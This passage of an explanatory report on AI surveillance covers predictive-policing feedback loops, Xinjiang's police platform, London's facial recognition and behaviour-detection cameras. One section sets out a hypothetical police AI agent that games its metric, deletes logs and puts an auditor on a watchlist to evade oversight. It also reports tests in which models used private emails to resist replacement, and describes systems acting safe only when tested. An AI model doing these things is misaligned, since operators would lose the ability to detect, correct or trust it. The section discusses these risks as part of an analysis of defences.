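| 10% in A, 11% in B | 52% | 53% | 54% | 56% | 100% |
| 10% in A, 20% in B | 67% | 70% | 77% | 84% | 100% |

With crime rates of 10% and 11%, the drift is so slow that B would not reach 90% even over a period as long as the present age of the universe. The drift can matter within a working life if the gap in crime rates is larger. It can also do so if the software has a short memory, because recent patrols then make up more of its data.

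Ensign and colleagues added forgetting to their model by giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every round. They ran it for 1,000 simulated days with drug crime figures from Oakland, California, that Kristian Lum and William Isaac had used in an earlier simulation. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, and one picked at random had 7. But the numbers of daily incidents estimated from drug use were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36, so the first area should have received 61% of the patrols. The model converged on sending it all of them. It did the same when the second area was replaced by the one with the second-most recorded incidents, where the first area's correct share was 57%.

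Real police records also include crimes that the public reports. These reports don't depend on where the patrols went, so they slow the loop considerably. If reports and patrol discoveries carry equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives B a final share of about 54% in the first row of the table and 73% in the second, instead of 100%. Both shares are still too high, and the calculation assumes that people report crime at the same rate everywhere.

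Ensign and colleagues propose a fix that discards some of the records. If patrols visit one area 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, the software should ignore 90% of the crimes they find in the first and 10% of those they find in the second. Suppose both areas have the same crime rate, and 1,000 visits turn up 90 crimes in the first and 10 in the second. The software keeps 9 from each and correctly treats the areas as equal. Ensign and colleagues also tested this filter on a version of PredPol, a commercial product that Los Angeles police used. Without the filter, its predictions varied wildly between simulations of the same year. The filter kept them near the correct values, though they were still noisy.

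The urn drifts even though anyone can read its contents, so drift does not require opaque software. Checking individual decisions would not help much, because a supervisor who asked why the officer was in B again would learn, correctly, that B had more crime on record. People can detect the error only by comparing the records with a measure that doesn't depend on patrols, such as a survey of victims. They can then correct it without changing the software, as long as they control the data that go in.

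Later studies have qualified these results. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed a trial in Los Angeles in which patrols followed software on some days and human analysts on others. It found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests. This is reassuring about the short term, but comparing days could easily miss a loop that builds up over years, and two of the three researchers had helped to found PredPol. *The Effect of Differential Victim Crime Reporting on Predictive Policing Systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) examined software that learns only from victims' reports, which should break the loop. In a simulation based on surveys from Bogotá, the software still misidentified where crime was highest, because victims in some districts were less likely to go to the police.

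### From gradual drift to deliberate action

Researchers in AI safety worry that a capable AI agent could come to pursue goals that nobody set and resist correction. The best-known supporters of this argument include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks, and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI. All three contributed to *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), which warned that people could irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems.

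The reasoning starts with training, in which developers reward an agent for behaving well rather than writing out its goals. The agent may learn an aim that earned rewards in training but leads to different behavior in use. Russell argues in *Human Compatible* (2019) that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it could not achieve the goal afterwards. More access and less scrutiny would also help it achieve its goal.

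Surveillance data would give an AI agent unusual means of evading human oversight. For example, developers might let an agent search joined police databases, edit watchlists and dispatch patrols, and reward it for reducing the number of unsolved cases. It might learn to solve cases, or to merge files so that fewer appear open. If an auditor came close to discovering this, the agent could look up the auditor's movements and contacts, delete the relevant log entries, or add the auditor to a watchlist. An agent with the same aim that could only book meeting rooms would be far less able to avoid detection. The scenario is hypothetical, but in simulated tests that Anthropic described in 2025, some models used private information from company emails to try to avoid being replaced.

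Most of the argument's supporters don't make surveillance central to it. They tend to discuss mass surveillance as something that powerful people might do with AI, and loss of control as a separate danger. *What Failure Looks Like* (2019), by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, comes closer to joining the two. It describes a gradual failure and a deliberate one. In the gradual case, AI systems get better and better at whatever is easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime rather than preventing crime. Police systems would at first lower the number of complaints by doing good work, and eventually by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. This could happen without any system planning a takeover. In the deliberate case, a system seeks influence for its own ends, behaves well while that serves them, and stops when people can no longer correct it.

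An operator would need different defences against gradual drift and deliberate action by the system. Nothing hides the traces of gradual drift, so an independent crime survey or a few randomly assigned patrols can reveal it. A system that acts deliberately might behave well whenever it detects a test, so a good result would be weaker evidence that it is safe. The operator would do better to limit the system's access, for example by letting it read databases but not change them, and by keeping the logs on a machine it cannot reach.

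Most surveillance systems that people encounter today are unlikely to act deliberately. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith restricts his argument to highly capable systems that make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people and their surroundings. A camera van that matches faces doesn't make plans, however accurate it is, and neither does software that scores air passengers. The argument starts to apply when an agency gives an AI agent unrestricted access to its databases and lets it act on what it finds.

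## The view that the danger lies in the people who run the system

Many critics of AI surveillance worry less about a system acting on its own than about what the people who run it will use it to do, and more reliable software doesn't reassure them. In *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, the journalist James Ball (2026) notes that most critics of mass surveillance have assumed it would not work as intended. Ball, who worked on the Guardian's coverage of Edward Snowden's leaks about the US National Security Agency (NSA), now expects it to work. He thinks the technology for watching everyone already exists, and that only policy and budgets determine whether a government uses it.

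Schneier on Security's *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged—and It Will Chill Social Progress* (2026), by the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the legal scholar Jon Penney, describes future systems that would detect a person jaywalking, add it to their government record and immediately issue a fine. Agencies say such systems are for safety, but Schneier and Penney think the real aim is often social control, and they expect the chilling effect to do the most lasting harm.

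### How cheap surveillance concentrates power

Governments used to collect far more than anyone could examine. Watching one person around the clock takes about 4.2 officers working 40-hour weeks, so watching 10,000 people takes about 42,000. Computers made it easier to collect data, but analysts still had to interpret it. Ball recalls that after spending billions of dollars on mass collection, the NSA could show Congress only one success, catching a donation of $8,500 to the Somali group al-Shabab. Schneier and Penney argue that AI removes the limit on how much can be examined, because software can now go through people's messages and answer detailed questions about their movements.

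China's police are already making this change. The Decoder's *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation, describes a system that finds clips matching what an officer types in, such as a woman wearing a red hat. The upgrade is cheap because most of the cameras are already in place. The Insider, a Russian news site, reports from the same investigation that China spent about 300 billion yuan on the first generation of cameras and equipment, while the budgets in 12 recent tenders ranged from just under 1 million to about 10 million yuan per district. If all of China's roughly 2,800 counties and urban districts spent 10 million yuan, the total would be less than a tenth of the original cost.

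Joining databases also removes people's practical anonymity, the protection they have when facts about them are scattered among offices that don't share records. Suppose that in a city of a million people, a train journey, a clinic visit and a purchase each match one resident in 100. Each record alone leaves 10,000 candidates, but if the three are unrelated, only about one person would match all three. Ball opens his article with an imagined crackdown on American protesters, in which agencies identify anonymous organisers by linking records in a similar way. Someone who once used a social media account to log in to a delivery service has connected that account to a home address.

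As Gielas noted, software removes the need for informants and clerks who might have second thoughts. It also leaves fewer people who could talk to a journalist. If 500 people know about an illegal operation and each independently has a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance that nobody does is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%. If only 20 people know, that chance is about 82%. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to seizures of power, which have always depended on willing soldiers and officials. Suppliers may still object, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon, but an agency has far fewer suppliers than it once had clerks and informants.

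Function creep happens because new uses are so easy to add. An agency has to justify the expense of cameras and databases once, usually by pointing to a serious threat such as terrorism. After that, looking for another kind of person may take only a new search term or watchlist entry. Few people object because those affected by the new use, unlike the officers who benefit, usually don't know about it. The new purpose can be trivial, as when American police used Flock's number plate cameras to find a pretext for searching a man's car for cannabis.

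Research on China supports part of this argument. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu Xu, 2021) explains why better information can lead a government to treat its people worse. A government that can't tell who its opponents are has to keep the whole population reasonably content, but once it can identify them, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else. Xu compared Chinese counties over time and found that digital surveillance led to more arrests of activists and higher security spending, but fewer public goods. *AI-tocracy* (Martin Beraja and colleagues, 2023) found that local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. Neither study can fully separate the effects of the technology from those of other ways a worried government tightens control.

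### What the Xinjiang platform collects and flags

The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in the far western Chinese region of Xinjiang, is one of the best-documented examples of automated data analysis used on a whole population. Xinjiang is home to the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. In the Associated Press investigation *Amazon, IBM, and Dell helped build China’s surveillance state brick by brick*, Kang (2025) traces the idea to deadly riots there in 2009. Engineers for the regional government told Kang that officials blamed the police for missing the warning signs. The police databases were unconnected, so the government set out to join them with records from banks, railways and phone companies. Human Rights Watch (2018) found police procurement notices for the platform dating from August 2016.

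For Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a security company took apart a copy of the phone app that connects officials to the platform. The researchers could read much of the app's code and recreate many of its screens, but they could not log in or examine the central system.

The platform collects data from cameras, some with facial recognition, and from checkpoints, petrol stations, electricity meters and parcel deliveries. Sensors pick up the identifying codes of passing phones. Officials add what they learn on home visits, including people's height, blood type, religious status and contacts abroad. The platform links all this data to each person's national identity number.

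Much of the flagging seems to follow simple rules. For example, if the person buying petrol is not the car's registered owner, the platform prompts an officer to investigate. The app also lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who stop using a smartphone, have more children than the law allows or collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm". A person can also come under investigation because a family member got a new phone number. Kang also describes 100-point scores from which administrators in Xinjiang deducted points for growing a beard, being between 15 and 55 years old, or being Uyghur.

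Human Rights Watch concluded that finding real terrorists was not a central goal of the platform. It is an unusual case of function creep because its purpose was already fairly broad at the start, yet its uses still multiplied. According to the Taipei Times (2018), official reports credited the platform with helping to catch petty thieves and find Uyghur officials who were disloyal to the Communist Party.

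### What officers must do with a flag

A flag reaches an officer's phone as an "investigative mission". The officer questions the person or their relatives, may check their phone, and records details such as bank accounts and vehicles. The officer then fills in a form stating whether the person seems suspicious and needs further investigation. When a checkpoint recognises someone on a list, the app can display an instruction to collect information, hold the person for questioning or arrest them immediately.

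*Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four southern prefectures between 19 and 25 June 2017. The Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command, which directed the crackdown, issued the bulletin. Journalists published it in 2019 as part of the China Cables, a set of secret party documents.

| Outcome | People | Share of those flagged |
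|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training" | 15,683 | 64% |
| Could not be detained for the time being | 5,508 | 23% |
| Put under preventive surveillance | 2,096 | 9% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 3% |
| No outcome given | 419 | 2% |

"Education and training" meant internment in a camp. Excluding people whom officers could not yet detain, 87% of those flagged went to a camp or a police cell. At most 2% of all those flagged could have been cleared, though the true share might be nearer 3% because the figures for the four prefectures add up to 200 more people than the total. By contrast, European officials who reviewed flagged air passengers rejected most of the matches.

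The officers' orders partly explain the difference. The command told them to choose between detention, "education" and milder measures according to the tags the platform had attached to each person, and to treat people with several tags more harshly. *Bulletin No. 20* (2017), issued four days later, set out what to do if an officer was unsure. The platform had screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users of a file-sharing app called Kuai Ya and found 40,557 with "harmful tags". By the command's count, these included 32 people who had joined terrorist organisations. Officials were to check everyone individually, report back within three days, and detain anyone they could not clear for "concentrated training".

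### Where the platform stands in 2026

Recent evidence shows more about what the police buy than about whom the platform flags. *Hardwired Repression* (Kondi, 2026), a report for the research organisation C4ADS, describes the platform as still in use. It cites an October 2024 contract for 15 facial recognition devices to control access to the canteen and other buildings at a vocational school in Xinjiang. When a student broke a curfew, the system would send out an alert with their photograph. According to Kondi, the authorities wound down the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020 but continued to coerce people through forced labour.

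A second C4ADS report, *Monitoring the Frontier* (Kondi, 2026), analyses government purchases in Xinjiang, Tibet, Inner Mongolia and Hong Kong. It covers 346,298 records, according to *How China surveils the "Five Poisons"* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026), and those from Xinjiang run to April 2025. Police bureaus were the main buyers of surveillance equipment and were acquiring AI tools that identify people from their bodies. Kondi found similar systems in all four regions. In Inner Mongolia they covered people outside the groups the Communist Party officially treats as its greatest threats, so the methods have spread to new targets as well as new places.

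Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), published in August, reports that mass surveillance continues in Xinjiang and that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims remain in prison. The Xinjiang government told the Associated Press in 2025 that it uses surveillance to fight terrorism and crime, respects people's rights and does not target any ethnic group. The last claim is hard to reconcile with a scoring system that took points off for being Uyghur. None of the recent reports gives weekly figures like those of 2017, so outsiders don't know how many people the platform flags today or what share of them officers detain.

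### Who controls the platform

Xinjiang could be an example of a machine out of control, of a state in full control of its machine, or of officials ordered to obey a machine. The evidence for the first is weak. Campaign for Uyghurs (2026), an advocacy group, writes that the authorities often flag people as suspicious without any human decision-maker. That may well be true of the flag, but the bulletins show officials deciding what happened to each person next. People also chose the categories. Human Rights Watch could not tell how far the central system used more advanced algorithms, so parts of it may have learned. Still, nothing in the app or the bulletins suggests that the platform rewrote its own criteria.

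The state controlled what the platform was for, who ran it and what a flag could lead to, but it had much less control over the platform's accuracy and its own staff. In Bulletin No. 14, the command complained that local officials were checking people poorly and that some people on the list were dead.

The documents most closely describe officials who obeyed a machine because they were ordered to. This differs from automation bias, because an officer in Xinjiang might have thought a flag was absurd and acted on it anyway. The app scored officials on how well they completed their tasks. Human Rights Watch found that failing to carry out the campaign could be dangerous, especially for officials from ethnic minorities, because the authorities running it also detained officials they considered disloyal. Officials did check the system's results, but the purpose of the check was to carry out the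 campaign. No independent court or free press could question the results.

Xinjiang fits the argument about staff less well. The platform did not let the state manage with fewer people. The authorities sent 200,000 officials to visit and watch families, and one official described colleagues whose eyes were red and tired from trying to keep up with the work the platform generated. The software helped superiors supervise the people who might refuse, rather than replacing them. It did not stop leaks either, since someone passed on the bulletins and former engineers talked to reporters. Newer software that searches footage and reads messages might reduce the need for staff, but Xinjiang in 2017 is not evidence that it has.

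### Errors that nobody intended

People who blame the operators can underestimate the harm done by mistakes. Ball quotes the philosopher Seth Lazar, who thinks governments' incompetence is all that still protects individual rights. In Xinjiang, incompetence also put people in danger. The list of 24,412 included people who had moved away and people whose phones or documents did not match their names. The command called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered officials to pursue them, rather than treating these cases as possible errors in the data.

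Errors can also create the behaviour that the software looks for. A student abroad, whom Human Rights Watch called Aylin, told the organisation about an official's call to her mother. The mother said she had had her phone number for 11 years, and the official accused her of lying, saying it was seven. Frightened, she got a new SIM card using her son's identity card. Two days later the authorities detained them both for buying the card and using it to call Aylin. Whoever was right, the discrepancy had led her to use a phone registered to someone else, which is one of the things the platform flags.

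The rules about relatives can spread a mistake further because one of the app's categories covers people related to anyone the platform monitors. If officials wrongly put one person under monitoring, then added five relatives and five relatives of each of those, the original error would affect 31 people, even if no official intended that result. A former detainee told Human Rights Watch that his family's identity cards had set off alarms at checkpoints ever since the authorities took him away.

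These cases show that good intentions would not be enough to make such a platform safe. But the operators still decide how much harm an error does. A European reviewer who could not justify a match could discard it, while an officer in Xinjiang had orders to detain the person. Greater accuracy would also not help Yang Guoliang, a farmer in eastern China whose family has fought the seizure of its land since 2009. The police already correctly predicted that the family would try to travel to Beijing to complain. Kang reports that the government receives the family's train tickets, hotel bookings and phone calls, and that masked men have seized them when they tried to make the trip, often before they had left.

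## The view that AI surveillance can be kept under control

Police chiefs, ministers and some researchers in Britain think AI surveillance catches dangerous people and that ordinary rules can keep it in check. Their main example is the London Metropolitan Police's use of live facial recognition. They attach great importance to the fact that an officer who doubts an alert can let the person walk on. Officers in Xinjiang had to act on a flag even if they doubted it.

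Sir Mark Rowley, the Metropolitan Police commissioner, defended the force's use of live facial recognition in April 2026, after the High Court found its policy lawful. In the force's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, he credits the cameras with more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024. In 2025 the cameras scanned more than three million faces and produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest. Rowley concludes that the police would now need a reason not to use the technology.

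### Why supporters think it is governable

Supporters point out that the software does not choose its own targets or settings. According to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition*, the ten vans that police forces received in August 2025 run the same algorithm that the National Physical Laboratory tested. People also set the threshold, which the Metropolitan Police never puts below 0.6 and typically puts at 0.64, on a different scale from the Corsight product described earlier.

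An officer then decides what to do about each alert. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that officers did not stop four of the ten people falsely flagged in the year to September 2025, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each.

Supporters also compare the software with people, who are not very good at recognising strangers. Researchers writing in The Conversation in February 2026 cite two standard tests in which people judge whether two photographs show the same person. Error rates reached 32.5% in one and 34% in the other, while the leading algorithms miss fewer than 1% of true matches and wrongly match about 0.3% of other faces. The people and the algorithms took different tests, so the comparison is only rough. Human error also weakens one of the safeguards, because an officer who checks an alert has to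 compare two faces, although the officer can also ask the person's name.

Finally, a facial recognition deployment leaves records, whereas an officer scanning a crowd from memory leaves no count of the faces they misjudged. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) lists the place, duration, threshold, number of faces, alerts and outcomes for every deployment. Anyone can check that the threshold was 0.64 each time up to mid-October, or find mistakes such as the Catford entry for 10 September, which lists 13 alerts but counts 13 as true and one as false. The log gives the size of each watchlist but not who was on it or why, so it is much better evidence of how the technology performs than of how people choose its targets.

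### From watchlist to stop

The police first choose a place for the deployment, usually a high street they consider a crime hotspot and occasionally an event such as a football match. Staff draw up a watchlist no more than 24 hours beforehand. It can include suspects, people wanted by the courts, missing people, and people who must obey court-imposed conditions, such as sex offenders. The Metropolitan Police's *Data Protection Impact Assessment*, an early version from around 2020, says that each entry has a photograph, a name, a date of birth and the reason for the police's interest. Staff carry the list to the system on an encrypted memory stick.

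The police put up signs and switch on the cameras. When an alert comes, an officer compares the two pictures before deciding whether to stop the person. The alert alone does not justify an arrest, because the officer still needs reasonable grounds to think the person has committed an offence.

On 16 January 2026 in Croydon, south London, the cameras ran for 4 hours and 14 minutes with 16,902 people on the watchlist. They scanned about 21,270 faces and produced 17 alerts, all of which the force classed as true. Officers arrested 13 people, dealt with one in another way and took no action over three.

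The video can be kept much longer than the face data of people who don't match the watchlist. Under the early assessment, the force could keep footage for up to 31 days, and longer for investigations or complaints. The government's guide says the system blurs the faces of people who are not on the watchlist. The force must delete the watchlist from the memory stick within 24 hours of the deployment ending, and how well the deployment went is then reviewed.

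The force calls each watchlist "bespoke", but the sizes in the log suggest that it may be using one London-wide list with small changes. On 6 January it used a watchlist of 16,843 entries in Ilford, in east London, and one of 16,834 in Harrow, on the other side of the city. Lists this similar in size could still contain different names. By 16 October the watchlist had 18,561 entries, about 10% more.

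### The Croydon pilot

The force also held its first trial of fixed cameras instead of vans in Croydon. From October 2025 to March 2026, it mounted them on lampposts and other street furniture at both ends of the high street. Staff watched the pictures remotely, and the cameras ran only when officers were on the street to respond.

The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition* (2026) reports 173 arrests and one false alert over 24 operations, during which more than 470,000 people passed the cameras. Those arrested included a man wanted for rape and a woman who had been unlawfully at large for more than 20 years. Thirty-seven arrests were for breaches of court-imposed conditions. Crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, and offences of violence against women and girls fell by 21%.

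The single false alert is strong evidence that the software rarely picks out the wrong person. It made roughly 8 billion comparisons between faces, using a list of about 17,000 people. The laboratory's worst-case estimate, one false alert per 6,000 people with a list of 10,000, would have meant at least 78 false alerts. One false alert is too few to fix the rate precisely, but even a true rate of one in 84,000 would produce one or none only about 2.5% of the time. Other forces have claimed more than their numbers support. Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop* reports that Sussex Police called its system "100 percent" accurate after three months with 61 alerts and no false ones. If 5% of alerts were wrong, 61 correct alerts in a row would still occur about 4% of the time.

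Big Brother Watch, a British civil liberties group, objects to measuring false alerts as a share of faces scanned, because a big enough crowd makes any number of mistakes look tiny. It prefers to measure them as a share of all alerts, which was 89.9% in South Wales by May 2023. This was a powerful criticism at the time, but London now does well on both measures. South West Londoner calculates that false alerts there fell from 87.5% of all alerts in 2020 to 0.56% in 2025. In Croydon, one of the 161 alerts logged between January and March 2026 was false.

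One false alert also can't show whether the system treats groups equally. BBC News reported that eight of the ten people falsely flagged across London in the year to September 2025 were black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends partly on how many of the people scanned were black. If half were, chance alone would produce eight or more out of ten about 5% of the time, but if 40% were, it would do so only about 1% of the time. The make-up of the watchlist matters too, since having many black faces on the list makes false matches with black passers-by more likely. Without knowing the racial make-up of both the people scanned and the watchlist, outsiders can't tell whether the force is right.

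The false-alert count also leaves out the larger group of people whom the software identified correctly but officers had no reason to arrest. Of the 161 Croydon alerts from January to March, 89 ended in an arrest and 57 in no action. Some of the 57 were probably obeying court conditions. The Metropolitan Police's *Arrest landmark for Met officers using live facial recognition* explains that officers often stop people to check this, and find a breach only 21% of the time. The force regards these checks as a benefit because people who expect them may be more careful, but those who have kept to the rules may disagree.

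### Whether the cameras reduced crime

The claimed fall in crime is much weaker evidence than the false-alert figure. The force compared crime in Croydon only with crime there a year earlier, and published no figures for a similar area without the cameras. If crime in comparable town centres fell by 8% over the same period, for example, only about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall would be left to explain.

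The force also chose Croydon partly because it was a crime hotspot. Crime often falls anyway in a place picked after an unusually bad spell.

Croydon already had facial recognition cameras before the pilot. Inside Croydon's *Met claims 103 arrests during facial recognition camera trial* (2026) reports that cameras there had led to 249 arrests since the start of 2024, so about 146 came before the pilot. Some of those probably fell in the months the force used for comparison, which means the figures at best compare more use of facial recognition with less.

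Extra officers could also account for part of the fall, because neighbourhood teams attended every operation. An arrest every 35 minutes means the cameras ran for about 101 hours, a little over 2% of the six months. They could still have reduced crime at other times by removing prolific offenders. The force reports that 61% of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon, which makes this plausible, but this does not show how many crimes those people would otherwise have committed.

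Computer Weekly reported that the Metropolitan Police had promised to evaluate the pilot and had no plans to install such cameras elsewhere. In June 2026, the force's *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots* (2026) cited the fall in crime as a reason to install them in the West End and Soho by December and in more of London from 2027. The force could use the expansion to get better evidence by listing 20 suitable high streets, drawing lots to decide which get cameras first, and comparing crime there with crime in those still waiting.

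### Arrests in Hampshire and Suffolk

London's results may not apply elsewhere. The table combines the Metropolitan Police's figures with figures for two other forces from Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

| Deployments | Faces scanned | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Croydon pilot, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 173 | about 2,700 |
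| All London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 962 | about 3,100 |
| Hampshire and Isle of Wight, 20 over a year | 406,001 | 26 | about 15,600 |
| Suffolk, three in August 2026 | 82,590 | 4 | about 20,600 |

Suffolk's figure makes the cameras look more effective than they were. Officers made two of the four arrests at a deployment where the system raised no alerts, so something else must have led to them. Without those two, Suffolk scanned about 41,300 faces per arrest. Other forces' totals may also include arrests that the cameras did not lead to.

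The arrest rate depends heavily on where the police put the cameras. In Hampshire, four operations in Southampton produced nine arrests, or one per 6,800 faces scanned, while the force's other 16 deployments produced one per 20,300 or so. Arrest rates in London vary just as much. On Tottenham Court Road, a busy shopping street, the cameras scanned 55,970 faces on 23 April 2026 and officers made three arrests. Shoppers and commuters from all over the city pass through such places, and few of them are on any watchlist.

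The cameras may be worthwhile even with a low yield, because one arrest for rape may matter more than many for missing a court date. But none of these figures includes the police time used. If ten officers attended each Croydon operation, an arrest every 35 minutes would take nearly six hours of police work. The police might have found some of the same people by knocking on their doors. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* notes that the government has acknowledged keeping no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from live facial recognition.

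### Checking people without suspicion

Big Brother Watch would object to the cameras even if they never made a mistake. Jasleen Chaggar, its senior legal and policy officer, says in comments published by the group that the technology makes every passer-by a suspect and so reverses the presumption of innocence. The police normally need a reason to check someone's identity, but the cameras check everyone who passes, and people can avoid them only by staying off the street.

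The government answered in November 2026, after a consultation that drew 13,845 responses. Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality* quotes it as agreeing that the police should use the technology only when "necessary, proportionate and justified". The government stresses that the system immediately deletes the biometric data of anyone who doesn't trigger an alert. It also promises a law that would make the police weigh the seriousness of the crime, the scale of the deployment and its effect on people's rights.

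Deleting the data is a good answer to the fear that the police will build up a record of where everyone goes, but it does little to address Chaggar's complaint, which is about the check itself. People who think a scan that leaves no trace does no harm can accept even 20,000 scans per arrest, while for those who see each scan as a small search, Hampshire searched people 406,001 times to make 26 arrests. Better software won't settle that disagreement, though someone who thinks a scan is a minor intrusion might accept it in Croydon but not in Suffolk.

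Many people who responded to the consultation wanted facial recognition to be exceptional rather than routine, but police in Croydon already use it about once a week. The police also largely set their own limits on it, which the London Assembly member Zoë Garbett criticises in *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (2026). William Webster, the UK's Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, is more hopeful. He says in Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail* that the planned law could protect people's rights while letting the police make good use of the technology, but he asks whether the new watchdog will have the resources and expertise it needs.

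Ministers already plan to extend live facial recognition to "general immigration enforcement", including finding undocumented people who may have committed no other offence. Rowley justifies the cameras by pointing to rapists, violent criminals and people wanted by the courts. Using them to find someone who has overstayed a visa would need a different argument.

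## Do surveillance systems in use learn and act on their own?

Some surveillance systems keep learning while in use, and some act without waiting for a person, but few do both. Police facial recognition, which gets most of the attention, usually runs a fixed model. Systems that keep learning tend to have more mundane uses, such as cameras that learn how people normally move through a car park. In most cases, a person still decides whether to act on an alert.

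### Which systems keep learning

The facial recognition vans in Surrey and Sussex run a fixed model, but some companies improve their products with data collected on the street. In December 2025, the news site 404 Media reported that Flock, the American number plate camera company, was using freelance workers abroad to label footage, apparently from its cameras in the United States. The labels help to train later versions of the software, so drivers who pass a camera may be supplying training examples, though the camera itself doesn't change until Flock updates it.

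Platforms that join police databases are harder to assess. Abendzeitung's *NRW setzt auf Münchner Polizei-Software* describes VERA, which Bavaria's police run on Gotham, the Palantir software that Hesse also uses. Specially trained officers can search tens of millions of pieces of information, including details about witnesses, in seconds. An officer starts the search and reads the results, but outsiders can't tell how the software ranks them or whether the ranking changes with use.

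At least one widely sold product fits the definition of a self-learning system. Avigilon, a camera maker owned by Motorola Solutions, advertises a feature called Unusual Motion Detection that continuously learns the typical activity in a scene, without any rules from the user, and marks whatever differs from it. The feature only highlights video for a guard to review, so a bad update would usually waste the guard's time or let an intruder go unnoticed.

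PredPol, the crime-forecasting product that Ensign and colleagues simulated, also updated itself. Every day it used the latest crime reports to recalculate which small areas of a city were most at risk, and officers got a new map. The formula stayed the same, but the estimated risk of each area changed without anyone approving it. A large police force was already using a self-updating system years before judges in Luxembourg and Karlsruhe warned about such systems. Los Angeles police could still switch PredPol off, regardless of how it had affected their patrols, and they did so in 2020, citing cost.

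| System | How the software changes | Who acts on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Face-matching vans, Surrey and Sussex | Only when someone installs a new version | An officer decides whether to approach the person |
| Flock number plate cameras | The company trains new versions, partly on footage | Police decide whether to stop the car |
| VERA, Bavaria | Not publicly known | An officer reads the search results |
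| Avigilon's motion detection | Continuously, from the live picture | A guard looks at the marked video |
| PredPol, Los Angeles, until 2020 | Daily, from new crime reports | Patrols visited the marked areas |

### Which systems act without a person

When a surveillance system acts by itself, the action is usually small and immediate. A facial recognition turnstile, for example, opens for people on a list and stays shut for everyone else. Several Chinese cities have used cameras to shame jaywalkers by showing their faces on a public screen. In 2018, a camera in the city of Ningbo detected the face of Dong Mingzhu, the head of a large appliance company, in an advertisement on the side of a passing bus, and the system displayed her on the screen as a jaywalker. The traffic police admitted the mistake and deleted the picture.

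The Ningbo system did not have to learn anything to make this mistake. Avigilon's feature, by contrast, learns constantly but leaves any action to a guard. PredPol came closest to both learning and directing action, since its map changed daily and officers were expected to follow it, but they still decided whom to stop.

### The behaviour cameras in Mannheim and Hamburg

The German city of Mannheim has been testing behaviour-detection cameras since 2018, and Hamburg has tested the same technology on the Hansaplatz, a square near its main station. The software, developed by the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, tracks the movement of people's limbs to detect patterns such as hitting, kicking and strangling. When it finds one, it alerts the police, and a person checks the scene before deciding whether to send a patrol.

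Tom Jennissen, a critic of the technology, reported in the German civil liberties journal CILIP in 2026 that the project produced more than 1,400 alerts. The police considered 11 of them relevant, or about one in 127, and opened one criminal case. If an officer needed 30 seconds to check each alert, the police would spend more than an hour on checks for each relevant alert.

London's facial recognition is much more accurate than software that detects fights, with about 99.5% of its alerts identifying the right person. The task is easier because the system compares each face with a particular photograph, while fight detection must distinguish between movements that can look alike, such as a punch and a wave. Fights are also rare compared with harmless movement in a busy square, so false alarms can make up a large share of the alerts. Even a correct alert can be useless, for example when two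 friends are kicking at each other for fun.

Jennissen considers the project a failure. The figures support this view on efficiency, but they don't include the fights the software missed or show how many of the 11 incidents an officer watching the screens would have spotted anyway. They are stronger evidence that the software could not safely act alone. If it had sent out patrols itself, nearly 1,400 of them would have gone to incidents the police did not consider relevant.

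Hamburg's data protection commissioner describes the system as at most a useful assistant and considers it not much more intrusive than ordinary video surveillance. Jennissen disagrees because ordinary cameras rely on people knowing that somebody might be watching, while this software analyses everyone's behaviour all the time. Both can be right about the technology, since the software leaves decisions to officers but removes the limit their attention put on how many people they could watch.

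There is no public evidence that the cameras learn to recognize new movements on their own. Developers need people to label examples of each movement, and footage of real fights is scarce. In 2025, Netzpolitik, a German digital rights news site, reported that Hamburg's police were starting to train the software on footage of passers-by on the Hansaplatz. Footage of people crossing the square may therefore affect what a later version treats as suspicious, although developers still choose the categories.

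Other places are adopting similar systems despite the poor results. According to Jennissen, Berlin planned to install one from a different supplier, Adesso, at Kottbusser Tor, a busy square, in summer 2026 and to start regular operation after only a month of testing. Baden-Württemberg wants to extend the Mannheim model to more cities, and a police law that took effect in Saxony in August 2026 is meant to introduce behaviour detection there. Officials hope the software will reduce the number of staff needed. It can't reduce that number much if somebody has to review more than a hundred alerts to find one that matters, so officials could decide to have fewer alerts reviewed.

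### The new powers of Germany's federal police

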